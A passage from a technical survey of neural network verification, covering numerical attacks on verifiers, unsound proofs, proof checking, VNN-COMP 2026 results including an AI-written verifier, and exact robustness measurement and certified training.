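As a repair, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size before verification. This doesn't affect accuracy, but the two huge weights no longer cancel exactly. In about half of the cases, the change permanently disables the backdoor. In the other half, the backdoor still works but MIPVerify can detect it, and in their test it did so for 98.3% of the images. An authority could certify the changed network instead of the original, so that either outcome is safe. The repair targets this attack, and Zombori and colleagues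 expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Wrong verdicts for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to design the network. They used ordinary classifiers, trained to be robust, and chose the images instead:

1. Take an image that MIPVerify proves robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
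2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ε-box where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change that input at random, by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, until rounding errors make the running network choose another class.

They tried this on 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library. The method found a counterexample to MIPVerify's verdict in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in half of the cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise than the others.

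MIPVerify's verdict may have been correct for the same network in real arithmetic, but the running network did not compute the same function. These images were also unusual, because the correct class often led by less than a millionth somewhere in the box. Ordinary photographs will rarely produce such a case by chance, but an attacker who can choose the image can create one.

CROWN, the incomplete method behind many GPU verifiers, made no false claims on the 32 darkened MNIST images because its bounds were too loose to prove any of them robust. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false claim with a network they built for that purpose.

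They discuss several repairs:

- Verifying a slightly larger ε leaves a safety margin but guarantees nothing, since a network can amplify rounding errors.
- A solver that calculates with exact fractions would probably be too slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this.
- Directed rounding rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the result covers all possible errors. This is more practical, but the proof holds only for the implementation that the verifier modelled. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to less precise hardware can invalidate it.
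- With a quantized network, the verifier and the chip can perform exactly the same calculation, as in the bit-level encodings described earlier.

### Hidden counterexamples

Programming mistakes are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult queries. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof is accepted. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound.

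Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks to have known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of its ε-box and train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They keep a counterexample only if two strong attacks fail to find it, one of which restarts 1,000 times with 5,000 steps each. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property is false.

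Three of the tools claimed to have proved some of the false properties:

| Tool | Networks affected | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformers | 19 |

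α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use the library auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each small block of an image by its average, and the library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap. When they did, it computed incorrect bounds without any warning. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the mistake. The developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems.

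Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs by PyRAT or by Marabou's 2024 version, but this is only weak evidence that the two tools are free of such bugs. Neither supports the vision transformers, and a tool that often times out has fewer chances to produce a false proof. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 45% when it split neurons.

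### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the participants, Wu (2025) reported that the organisers, while preparing the 2025 competition report, had found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two rankings, one that allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples and one that didn't. The rankings differed only in that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

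A tolerance on the inputs can make a true property false. In the two-neuron network, the property y ≤ 2 holds for x1 up to 1. If the checker also accepts x1 = 1.0001, the network outputs 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property while another refutes it, and both answers would count as correct.

For 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly in the allowed set. They run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the output, as Ladner and colleagues describe. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. The rule makes the scoring reproducible,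 but a different runtime could still give a different result in borderline cases.

The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, NeuralSAT reportedly had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had 1. These counts include "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so they don't show how many false proofs each tool produced. Such an answer may be right about the property and fail only because of rounding or a badly written output file.

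### What a proof of "holds" contains

A counterexample is easy to check, but a "holds" verdict usually comes with no evidence. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to support this verdict with a proof tree that follows the search. Each branching point is a split, and each leaf contains a certificate that its constraints contradict each other.

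For the property y ≤ 2.5 on the two-neuron network, the proof has to show that y ≥ 2.5 is impossible. Take the leaf where both neurons are on. Its equations are

z1 − x1 − x2 = 0,
z2 − x1 + x2 = 0,
y − a1 − a2 = 0,
a1 − z1 = 0,
a2 − z2 = 0.

Adding all five equations gives y − 2·x1 = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so y − 2·x1 is at least 0.5. The certificate for this leaf is the list of multipliers, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

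Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list of multipliers exists whenever linear constraints have no solution. Finding the multipliers requires a solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The other two leaves also need upper bounds on the neurons' outputs. Since x1 − x2 never exceeds 2, neither does z2, and therefore a2 can't exceed 2 either. The last step uses the ReLU, which is not a linear constraint, so the proof records it as a separate lemma. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls z2 ≤ 2 the ground bound and a2 ≤ 2 the learned bound. The same argument gives a1 ≤ 2. The complete proof has three leaves:

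| Leaf | Combined equation | Smallest possible left side |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y − a1 − a2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y − a1 − a2 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y − 2·x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

A checker confirms that the splits cover both states of each neuron, that the lemmas follow, and that the left side can't be zero at any leaf. These checks don't depend on how Marabou chose its splits or found its multipliers.

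The multipliers don't have to be exact. Suppose rounding changes the last one in the leaf above from 1 to 0.999. The combined equation becomes

y − 2·x1 − 0.001·a2 + 0.001·z2 = 0,

and its left side is still at least 0.498. A solver can therefore find certificates in fast floating-point arithmetic, while the checker uses exact arithmetic. If the query were y ≥ 2.0001, the same error would ruin the certificate, because the original gap would be only 0.0001.

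On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues found that writing proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. Marabou produced a valid proof in almost all cases, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query.

Proof size is a bigger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof can need a lot of memory even for a small network, because its size depends heavily on the number of splits. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property, and a tree with that many splits has about as many leaves. With around 600 equations per leaf and an 8-byte multiplier for each equation, the certificates would take up about 7 gigabytes if the verifier stored every multiplier, including zeros.

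### Checking the checker

When a verifier produces a proof, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. This is an improvement because the checker is much simpler. Leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, according to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). However, Marabou's checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic in C++ (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025), so rounding errors or bugs could affect it too.

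*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) therefore proposed a new checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. It offers several checking modes, because the most reliable one is also the hardest to scale. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves in Imandra that the core of the checker is sound, so if it accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. The certified core and Marabou use different forms of Farkas' lemma. The proof that Marabou's certificates can be converted into the core's form was done on paper and has not been checked by the theorem prover.

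Even a perfect proof checker leaves some steps unchecked. Marabou's proofs don't cover its preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins. A mistake in reading the network file would also go unnoticed, since the proof would be correct for the wrong network. And a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't rule out rounding errors in the deployed network, which Jia and Rinard exploited.

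These proofs are also tied to one verifier. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in Alethe, an existing format for SMT solvers, so that independent checkers can read them. It also uses its proofs to learn clauses. A certificate shows which neuron states a contradiction depends on, and a solver needs this information to learn a short clause.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer instead designed a common proof format for neural network verifiers, the activation pattern tree. Any tool that splits neurons already has the on/off choices leading to each leaf, so it needs little extra work to produce the tree. If a proof contains only this tree, however, the checker must itself show that each leaf is impossible, which takes more work than checking a Farkas certificate. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* presents a checking algorithm, with a proof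 that it is correct, and reports that existing verifiers can produce proofs in this format efficiently and that the checker is much faster than earlier ones. Such a format would be useful for tools whose code few people have reviewed, like the AI-written Vibecheck.

Abstraction could make proofs smaller. The verifier replaces the network with a simpler one whose output is never lower, and proves the upper bound for the simpler network. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x1 + 1) could replace the two-neuron network. It is easy to prove that the neuron's output is at most 2, but the proof must also show that this output is never below y. The extended abstract of *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* presents what it describes as the first method for generating formal proofs of this second kind of claim, and calls the work preliminary.

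### Why the fastest tools rarely write proofs

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note that only a few verifiers can produce proofs, and that most developers put scalability before reliability. The competition gives developers little reason to add proof production, since a correct "holds" verdict earns ten points with or without a proof.

GPU verifiers already compute most of what a certificate needs. The slopes α and multipliers β in β-CROWN correspond to dual variables of a linear program, which play the same role as Farkas multipliers. A checker could use the stored values to repeat the last backward pass in exact arithmetic.

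The main obstacle is probably the amount of data in the proof. On the CIFAR-10 network Base, β-CROWN bounded about 510,000 subproblems per query, and roughly half of these would be leaves. Storing one 4-byte slope for each of the 3,172 ReLUs at every leaf would take more than 3 gigabytes. The proof would also have to justify the pre-activation bounds l and u, each of which comes from its own backward pass.

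Some of α,β-CROWN's other components would need separate proofs. For example, the cuts from a mixed-integer solver would need them because one invalid cut can exclude a real counterexample. For small networks, α,β-CROWN may leave the whole search to Gurobi, and the proof would then have to cover that search.

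## The verification competition and the size of network within reach

Researchers usually test their verifiers on networks and computers of their own choosing, which makes the reported speed-ups hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs all tools on the same queries. The 2026 results, presented in Lisbon on 24 July, are the best current evidence of how large a network complete verifiers can handle.

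### Formats and rules

The organisers distribute networks as ONNX files, an open format for exchanging trained networks between programs. The properties are in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes what a counterexample would look like. For the two-neuron network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the file would be:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
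(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

A tool answers "unsat" if no input meets all these conditions.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. The format also couldn't express properties that relate outputs to inputs or compare several runs of a network. Benchmark designers got around this by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, for example, the output of an aircraft taxiing controller has to stay close to a linear formula in its inputs, so the designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output and a layer that computes the formula.

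Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and that four benchmarks outside it came only in the new one. One of them tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, a property that involves comparing two runs of the same network. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 queries in this benchmark.

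Each team picks one of three types of cloud machine that cost the same to rent. The designers of a benchmark set a time limit for each query. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. Faster answers earn no extra points. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by those of the best tool and multiply by 100, so every benchmark has the same weight. The 12 queries of cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, count as much as the 1,080 sentence-classification queries of safeNLP. One correct verdict is worth about 8.3 points in cersyve and 0.09 in safeNLP. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero.

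### Winners and scores

α,β-CROWN has won every year since the first competition, which had no ranking. In 2024, PyRAT came second and Marabou third (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen and colleagues).

In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 3,373 queries in total. These are the top six:

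| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |

The highest possible score was 2,400, and α,β-CROWN scored below the maximum on only three benchmarks. It led Vibecheck by 65 points. Of these, 39 came from the binarized traffic-sign networks, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

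Penalties determined which tool finished third. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP queries, but 86 wrong or unsupported answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If wrong answers had earned no points instead of a penalty, NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

A second track contains benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main track. α,β-CROWN solved all 245 of its queries. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, both a proof and a counterexample earned points on at least one query. The tolerance rule described in the previous section allows this in borderline cases.

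### Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software people make by telling an AI what they want instead of writing the code themselves.

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score, got full marks on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and received no penalties. The other Stony Brook entry, nnenum, which Bak had worked on for years, scored 489.3, but it entered only half of the benchmarks and ran without a GPU.

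Most of Vibecheck's methods were already published. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with branch-and-bound on a GPU. Wehbe and Bak describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". Many benchmarks and results from earlier years were public, so the agent's code could be tested against known answers. Bak is an expert who helps organise the competition. The result is therefore good evidence that experienced researchers with a coding agent can catch up with most of the field in two months, but much weaker evidence that the agent can invent better verification methods.

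### Why parameter count misleads

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. One of the smallest networks, from the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, had 275 parameters and described a drone with its controller. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries about it, but PyRAT and NNV found only some of the counterexamples and proved nothing. NeuralSAT also entered but solved none.

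Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. In VGG16, about 124 million of the parameters are in the last three layers, which contain only about 8,000 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. More weights make each matrix multiplication slower, but the verifier has to relax or split only the unstable neurons.

The number of unstable neurons depends on how much of the input can change. Some VGG16 queries let only a single pixel change, which affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, though the effect spreads in later layers. Other queries allow all 150,528 input values to change, and α,β-CROWN proved those too. However, ordinary ImageNet classifiers are usually robust only to very small changes across the whole input, so these proofs don't mean that verifiers can handle VGG16 at every ε.

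The following table compares some of the benchmarks, with time limits given as averages per query. For the vision transformers, the table omits a doubtful result by the tool ACT, discussed below.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
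| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 209 s | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

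The number of inputs strongly affects how large a network can be verified. The TLLVerifyBench networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs. A verifier can cover the square of possible inputs with small boxes, so five tools solved every query. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 queries of NN4Sys, whose networks replace parts of databases and video streaming systems and have up to 37 million parameters but at most 308 inputs.

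Verifiers still fail mainly on image networks. α,β-CROWN left 209 queries in the main track unsolved, and 205 came from seven image benchmarks: vision transformers (77), CIFAR-100 (40), CORA (28), TinyImageNet (23), a set of certified-training networks (22), traffic signs (9) and the object detector YOLO (6).

A small enough ε can make even large image networks easy to verify. The MetaRoom queries simulate camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, and three tools solved 99 of the 100. The traffic-sign queries let each pixel change by 1 to 15 grey levels, and no tool proved any of them, although the networks have fewer than 2 million parameters. The 36 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found show that this was mainly because the networks were not robust.

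The size of network that a verifier can handle also depends on how the network was trained. The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same architecture as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, but its developers used CROWN's bounds during training. The result is therefore little evidence that verifiers can handle a ResNet-18 trained only for accuracy. The YOLO benchmark's designers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network and trained it to resist attacks. They also chose a fairly weak property, which holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object. α,β-CROWN proved it for 66 of 72 queries.

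Attention layers make a network harder to verify. Both benchmarks exclude the queries that were easiest to prove. Of the remaining queries without known counterexamples, α,β-CROWN proved 76% for the CIFAR-100 ResNets but only 61.5% for the vision transformers, even though the transformers have about a fortieth as many parameters.

Networks of the same size can take very different amounts of time to verify. The first 45 ACAS Xu queries in the list of running times by Ladner and colleagues appear to test one property on all 45 networks. The networks differ only in their weights, and the property covers the same input region for each, yet nnenum took one second on the fastest query and 78 seconds on the slowest.

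The size of network that can be verified therefore depends on its inputs, training and architecture, and on ε. With a few minutes per query, the best tools can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters if the networks have only a few inputs. For image classifiers with a few million parameters, the tools solve most queries if the networks were trained to be verifiable or ε is tiny. Transformers are still difficult to verify, even with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

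Tools can find counterexamples on larger inputs. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses a network with 1.2 million inputs, and four tools found counterexamples to all six queries.

### Progress since 2017

ACAS Xu allows the clearest comparison over time because its networks and ten original properties have not changed. In 2017, Reluplex took 110 hours to prove the first property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. If the 45 running times above are for this property, PyRAT proved it for all the networks in about 73 seconds in total. Reluplex failed to settle the property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled it within 116 seconds.

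Hardware explains some of this speed-up, and easier networks explain none of it. PyRAT had a GPU and 32 virtual processor cores, whereas Reluplex ran on one core. How much better algorithms helped is easier to see with nnenum, which took about eight minutes for the 45 networks on 64 virtual cores and no GPU. Even if 64 cores made nnenum 64 times as fast, it would still be about 12 times as fast as Reluplex with both on one core. Newer processors account for part of that 12-fold difference. But Bak and colleagues had already solved 180 ACAS Xu queries on a laptop in 2020, so better algorithms must have contributed a lot.

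For image networks, the three causes are harder to separate. MIPVerify's largest network in 2017 had 107,496 ReLUs but was a poor classifier. In 2021, Wang and colleagues still considered ImageNet-sized networks out of reach for branch-and-bound. The competition added VGG16 a year later, and by 2026 α,β-CROWN could prove every query about it. These results are evidence of better software and hardware, since a small verifier from 2017 could not in practice have loaded such a network. But they don't show that verifiers can now prove useful robustness for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

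The ReluSplitter benchmark reuses some queries from Oval21, a benchmark from the 2021 competition. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of these queries in 2026, although leading verifiers had failed to solve some altered Oval21 queries in Li and Nguyen's tests a year earlier.

The competition has offered the same three types of machine since 2024, and α,β-CROWN has used the same one every year. Any progress it has made since then on unchanged benchmarks must therefore come from its software or settings. Its team added new cuts and better splitting for nonlinear functions in 2024, and Clip-and-Verify in 2025. PyRAT's progress is harder to attribute because it switched from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU in 2026.

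Each score is relative to the best tool of that year, so scores can't measure progress from one year to the next. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the traffic-sign benchmark by solving 80% of the queries. If the number of queries solved by every tool rose by the same proportion the next year, their scores would stay the same.

### Problems with the ranking

The competition results partly reflect how well the teams tuned their tools. In 2024 and 2025, teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final queries, so they could not tune for individual images. But they usually know the networks and the type of property in advance, so other users may get worse results on a new network.

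Participants also design many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the main track, one of them with outside collaborators. α,β-CROWN would still have won in 2026 without those seven, since it got full marks on the other 17, while Vibecheck scored about 1,633 out of 1,700. Six of the 2026 competition report's nine authors belong to teams that entered a tool. The organisers publish the queries, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the ranking.

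The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks leave out the easiest proofs, so the share of all test images that a verifier can settle is higher than the percentages in the table. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 queries have known counterexamples. The designers kept these queries to catch tools that give false proofs. The vision transformer benchmark has almost no such queries.

That makes a false proof on the transformers hard to detect. ACT reported proving all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. No tool found a counterexample to its reported proofs, so ACT received full credit. Marabou reported a similar result in 2023 that turned out to be unsound. ACT's result may still be correct, but it needs independent confirmation. Removing that result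 would raise the other tools' scores on the benchmark but would not change the ranking.

The scoring can even reward guesses. With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, answering "unsat" without a proof gains points on average if the probability that the property holds is above 93.75%. A lower probability may be enough, because a false "unsat" is not penalized if no other tool finds the counterexample.

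SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if none of them violates the property. Its developer says these answers are not sound. SobolBox still gave 204 correct "unsat" answers and got full marks on LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench, with only two penalties overall. NNV and n2v also have a statistical mode, so some of their "unsat" answers may not be proofs either.

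Several benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best tools. α,β-CROWN solved every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and nine tools solved every query in LinearizeNN. Each of these still counts as much as a difficult benchmark.

A single ranking also hides differences between tools that solve similar numbers of queries. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured how many queries each verifier adds to what the others can solve, and found that the leading verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other did not. Running two different verifiers may therefore be more useful than giving the higher-ranked one twice as much time.

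The set of benchmarks changes every year, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. The two tracks together had 20 benchmarks in 2024, 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Even benchmarks that stay in the competition can change. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022 but now has two. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks specifically for tracking progress from year to year. In the longer term, they aim to require tools to submit a proof with every "unsat" answer.

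## Measuring adversarial robustness exactly

A classifier's robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have no counterexample within ε. An attack gives an upper bound on this share, because an image that survives the attack may still have a counterexample. An incomplete verifier gives a lower bound, because it may fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

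ADA Research's *Evaluation of models using CTRAIN*, a manual page for a training library, has an example with 1,000 MNIST images. The network classifies 992 of them correctly, an attack fails on 978 of those, and bound propagation proves 967 robust. Robust accuracy is therefore between 96.7% and 97.8%, and a complete verifier only has to check the 11 images that withstood the attack but were not proved robust. If it settles all 11, robust accuracy is known exactly, but any timeout leaves a gap between the two bounds.

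### The distance to the nearest counterexample

A complete verifier can also find the distance from each input to its nearest counterexample by binary search, halving the range with each query. For the two-neuron network and the input (0, 0), the property y ≤ 2.5 holds up to ε = 1.25. Suppose an attack has found a counterexample at a distance of 1.6. The verifier then checks ε = 0.8 (holds), 1.2 (holds), 1.4 (violated) and 1.3 (violated), so the distance is between 1.2 and 1.3.

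Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran this search with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Researchers kept proposing defences against attacks, and others kept breaking them, including seven defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Carlini and colleagues wanted a measurement of robustness that did not depend on the attack.

They used a digit classifier with 97% accuracy and 24 neurons in each layer, and a second version that had gone through adversarial training, in which the network learns from the counterexamples that an attack finds. For ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they searched for the nearest input that the network assigns to that class. The search started from the result of a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner and stopped at a precision of 0.001. They measured distance both by the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) and by the sum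 of all the changes (ℓ1). The ℓ1 searches took longer because they need an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. These are the averages over the searches that finished:

| Network | Distance | Finished | Attack's result | Nearest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
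| adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The attack did well on average, but in many cases the nearest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest counterexample. Starting the attack from random points nearby hardly helped.

To evaluate the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 ℓ∞ searches that had finished on both networks. Adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In 7 cases it reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average.

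No future attack can change these 35 results, but they are not a random sample. On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished mostly when a counterexample was close. The attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 in all 90. Over all 90 cases, adversarial training increased the attack's average distance by a factor of 3.5, so a factor of 4.2 is probably too high for the full set.

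The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, though too slow for large networks.

### Settling a whole test set

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. Their mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify found either a proof or a counterexample for each of the 10,000 test images, in about ten hours on eight processor cores. They also did this for networks of the same architecture trained for larger ε. The percentages in the first three columns after ε include misclassified images, and the last column follows from them:

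| ε | Broken by PGD | Not robust (exact) | Not proven by the earlier method | Robust share of the undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 58% |

At ε = 0.1, the gradient attack PGD failed to find a counterexample for 27 images that have one, and the earlier incomplete method failed to prove robustness for 144 images that are robust. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed counterexamples for 976 images. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one was almost ε away from the image.

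Timeouts prevented an exact result for some other networks, including an adversarially trained one with the same architecture as those in the table. PGD broke 4.10% of that network's images at ε = 0.1, almost the same share as in the first row. But MIPVerify could only show that between 4.21% and 7.21% were not robust, so it remained unclear which of the two networks was more robust.

### Certified training

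Adversarial training minimises the network's error on the worst input that an attack finds in the ε-box. This error underestimates the true worst case. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, computed from proven bounds on the outputs. The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic during training. Its bounds are loose at first, but training changes the weights until the bounds are tight enough to be useful.

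This can make the network itself worse. In the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4, and the true maximum is 2. Suppose training removes x2 from the second neuron, so that z2 = x1. The interval bound then falls to y ≤ 3, but the true maximum rises from 2 to 3.

Newer methods therefore combine the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP minimises

α × (error computed from IBP bounds) + (1 − α) × (error under attack),

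where α is between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.) SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an input found by an attack. That box doesn't cover all allowed inputs, so the error computed during training is no longer a true upper limit. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Networks trained this way are more accurate, but simple bounds prove less about them. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by two of its 255 steps:

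| Training method | Standard accuracy | Proven by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

Complete verification reverses the ranking obtained with CROWN, under which the two older methods seem to give the most robust networks. The original MTL-IBP paper reported a certified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with complete verification. No verifier can certify 63.24% for the IBP network in the table, because its accuracy under attack is only 57.50%.

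At ε = 8/255, the choice of verifier matters much less. Complete verification raised the published MTL-IBP score only from 34.64% to 35.44%. The retrained network reached only 38.06% under attack, so better verifiers can't raise the scores of such networks much. Kaulen and colleagues found that training methods had hardly improved at this ε since IBP.

In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) criticise the field for evaluating training methods with different certification methods. They point out that because evaluation takes so much computation, many papers copy competing methods' scores from earlier publications, even when the verifier and time limit were different.

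Settings affect the scores too. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each training method and benchmark. For SABR at 2/255, this tuning raised standard accuracy from the 79.24% in the original paper to 81.96%, and certified accuracy from 62.84% to 64.11%. They followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test set, which they call "clearly problematic". When they chose settings on separate images, test-set results were consistently worse at 2/255, so published scores are probably too high.

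### When timeouts hide the ranking

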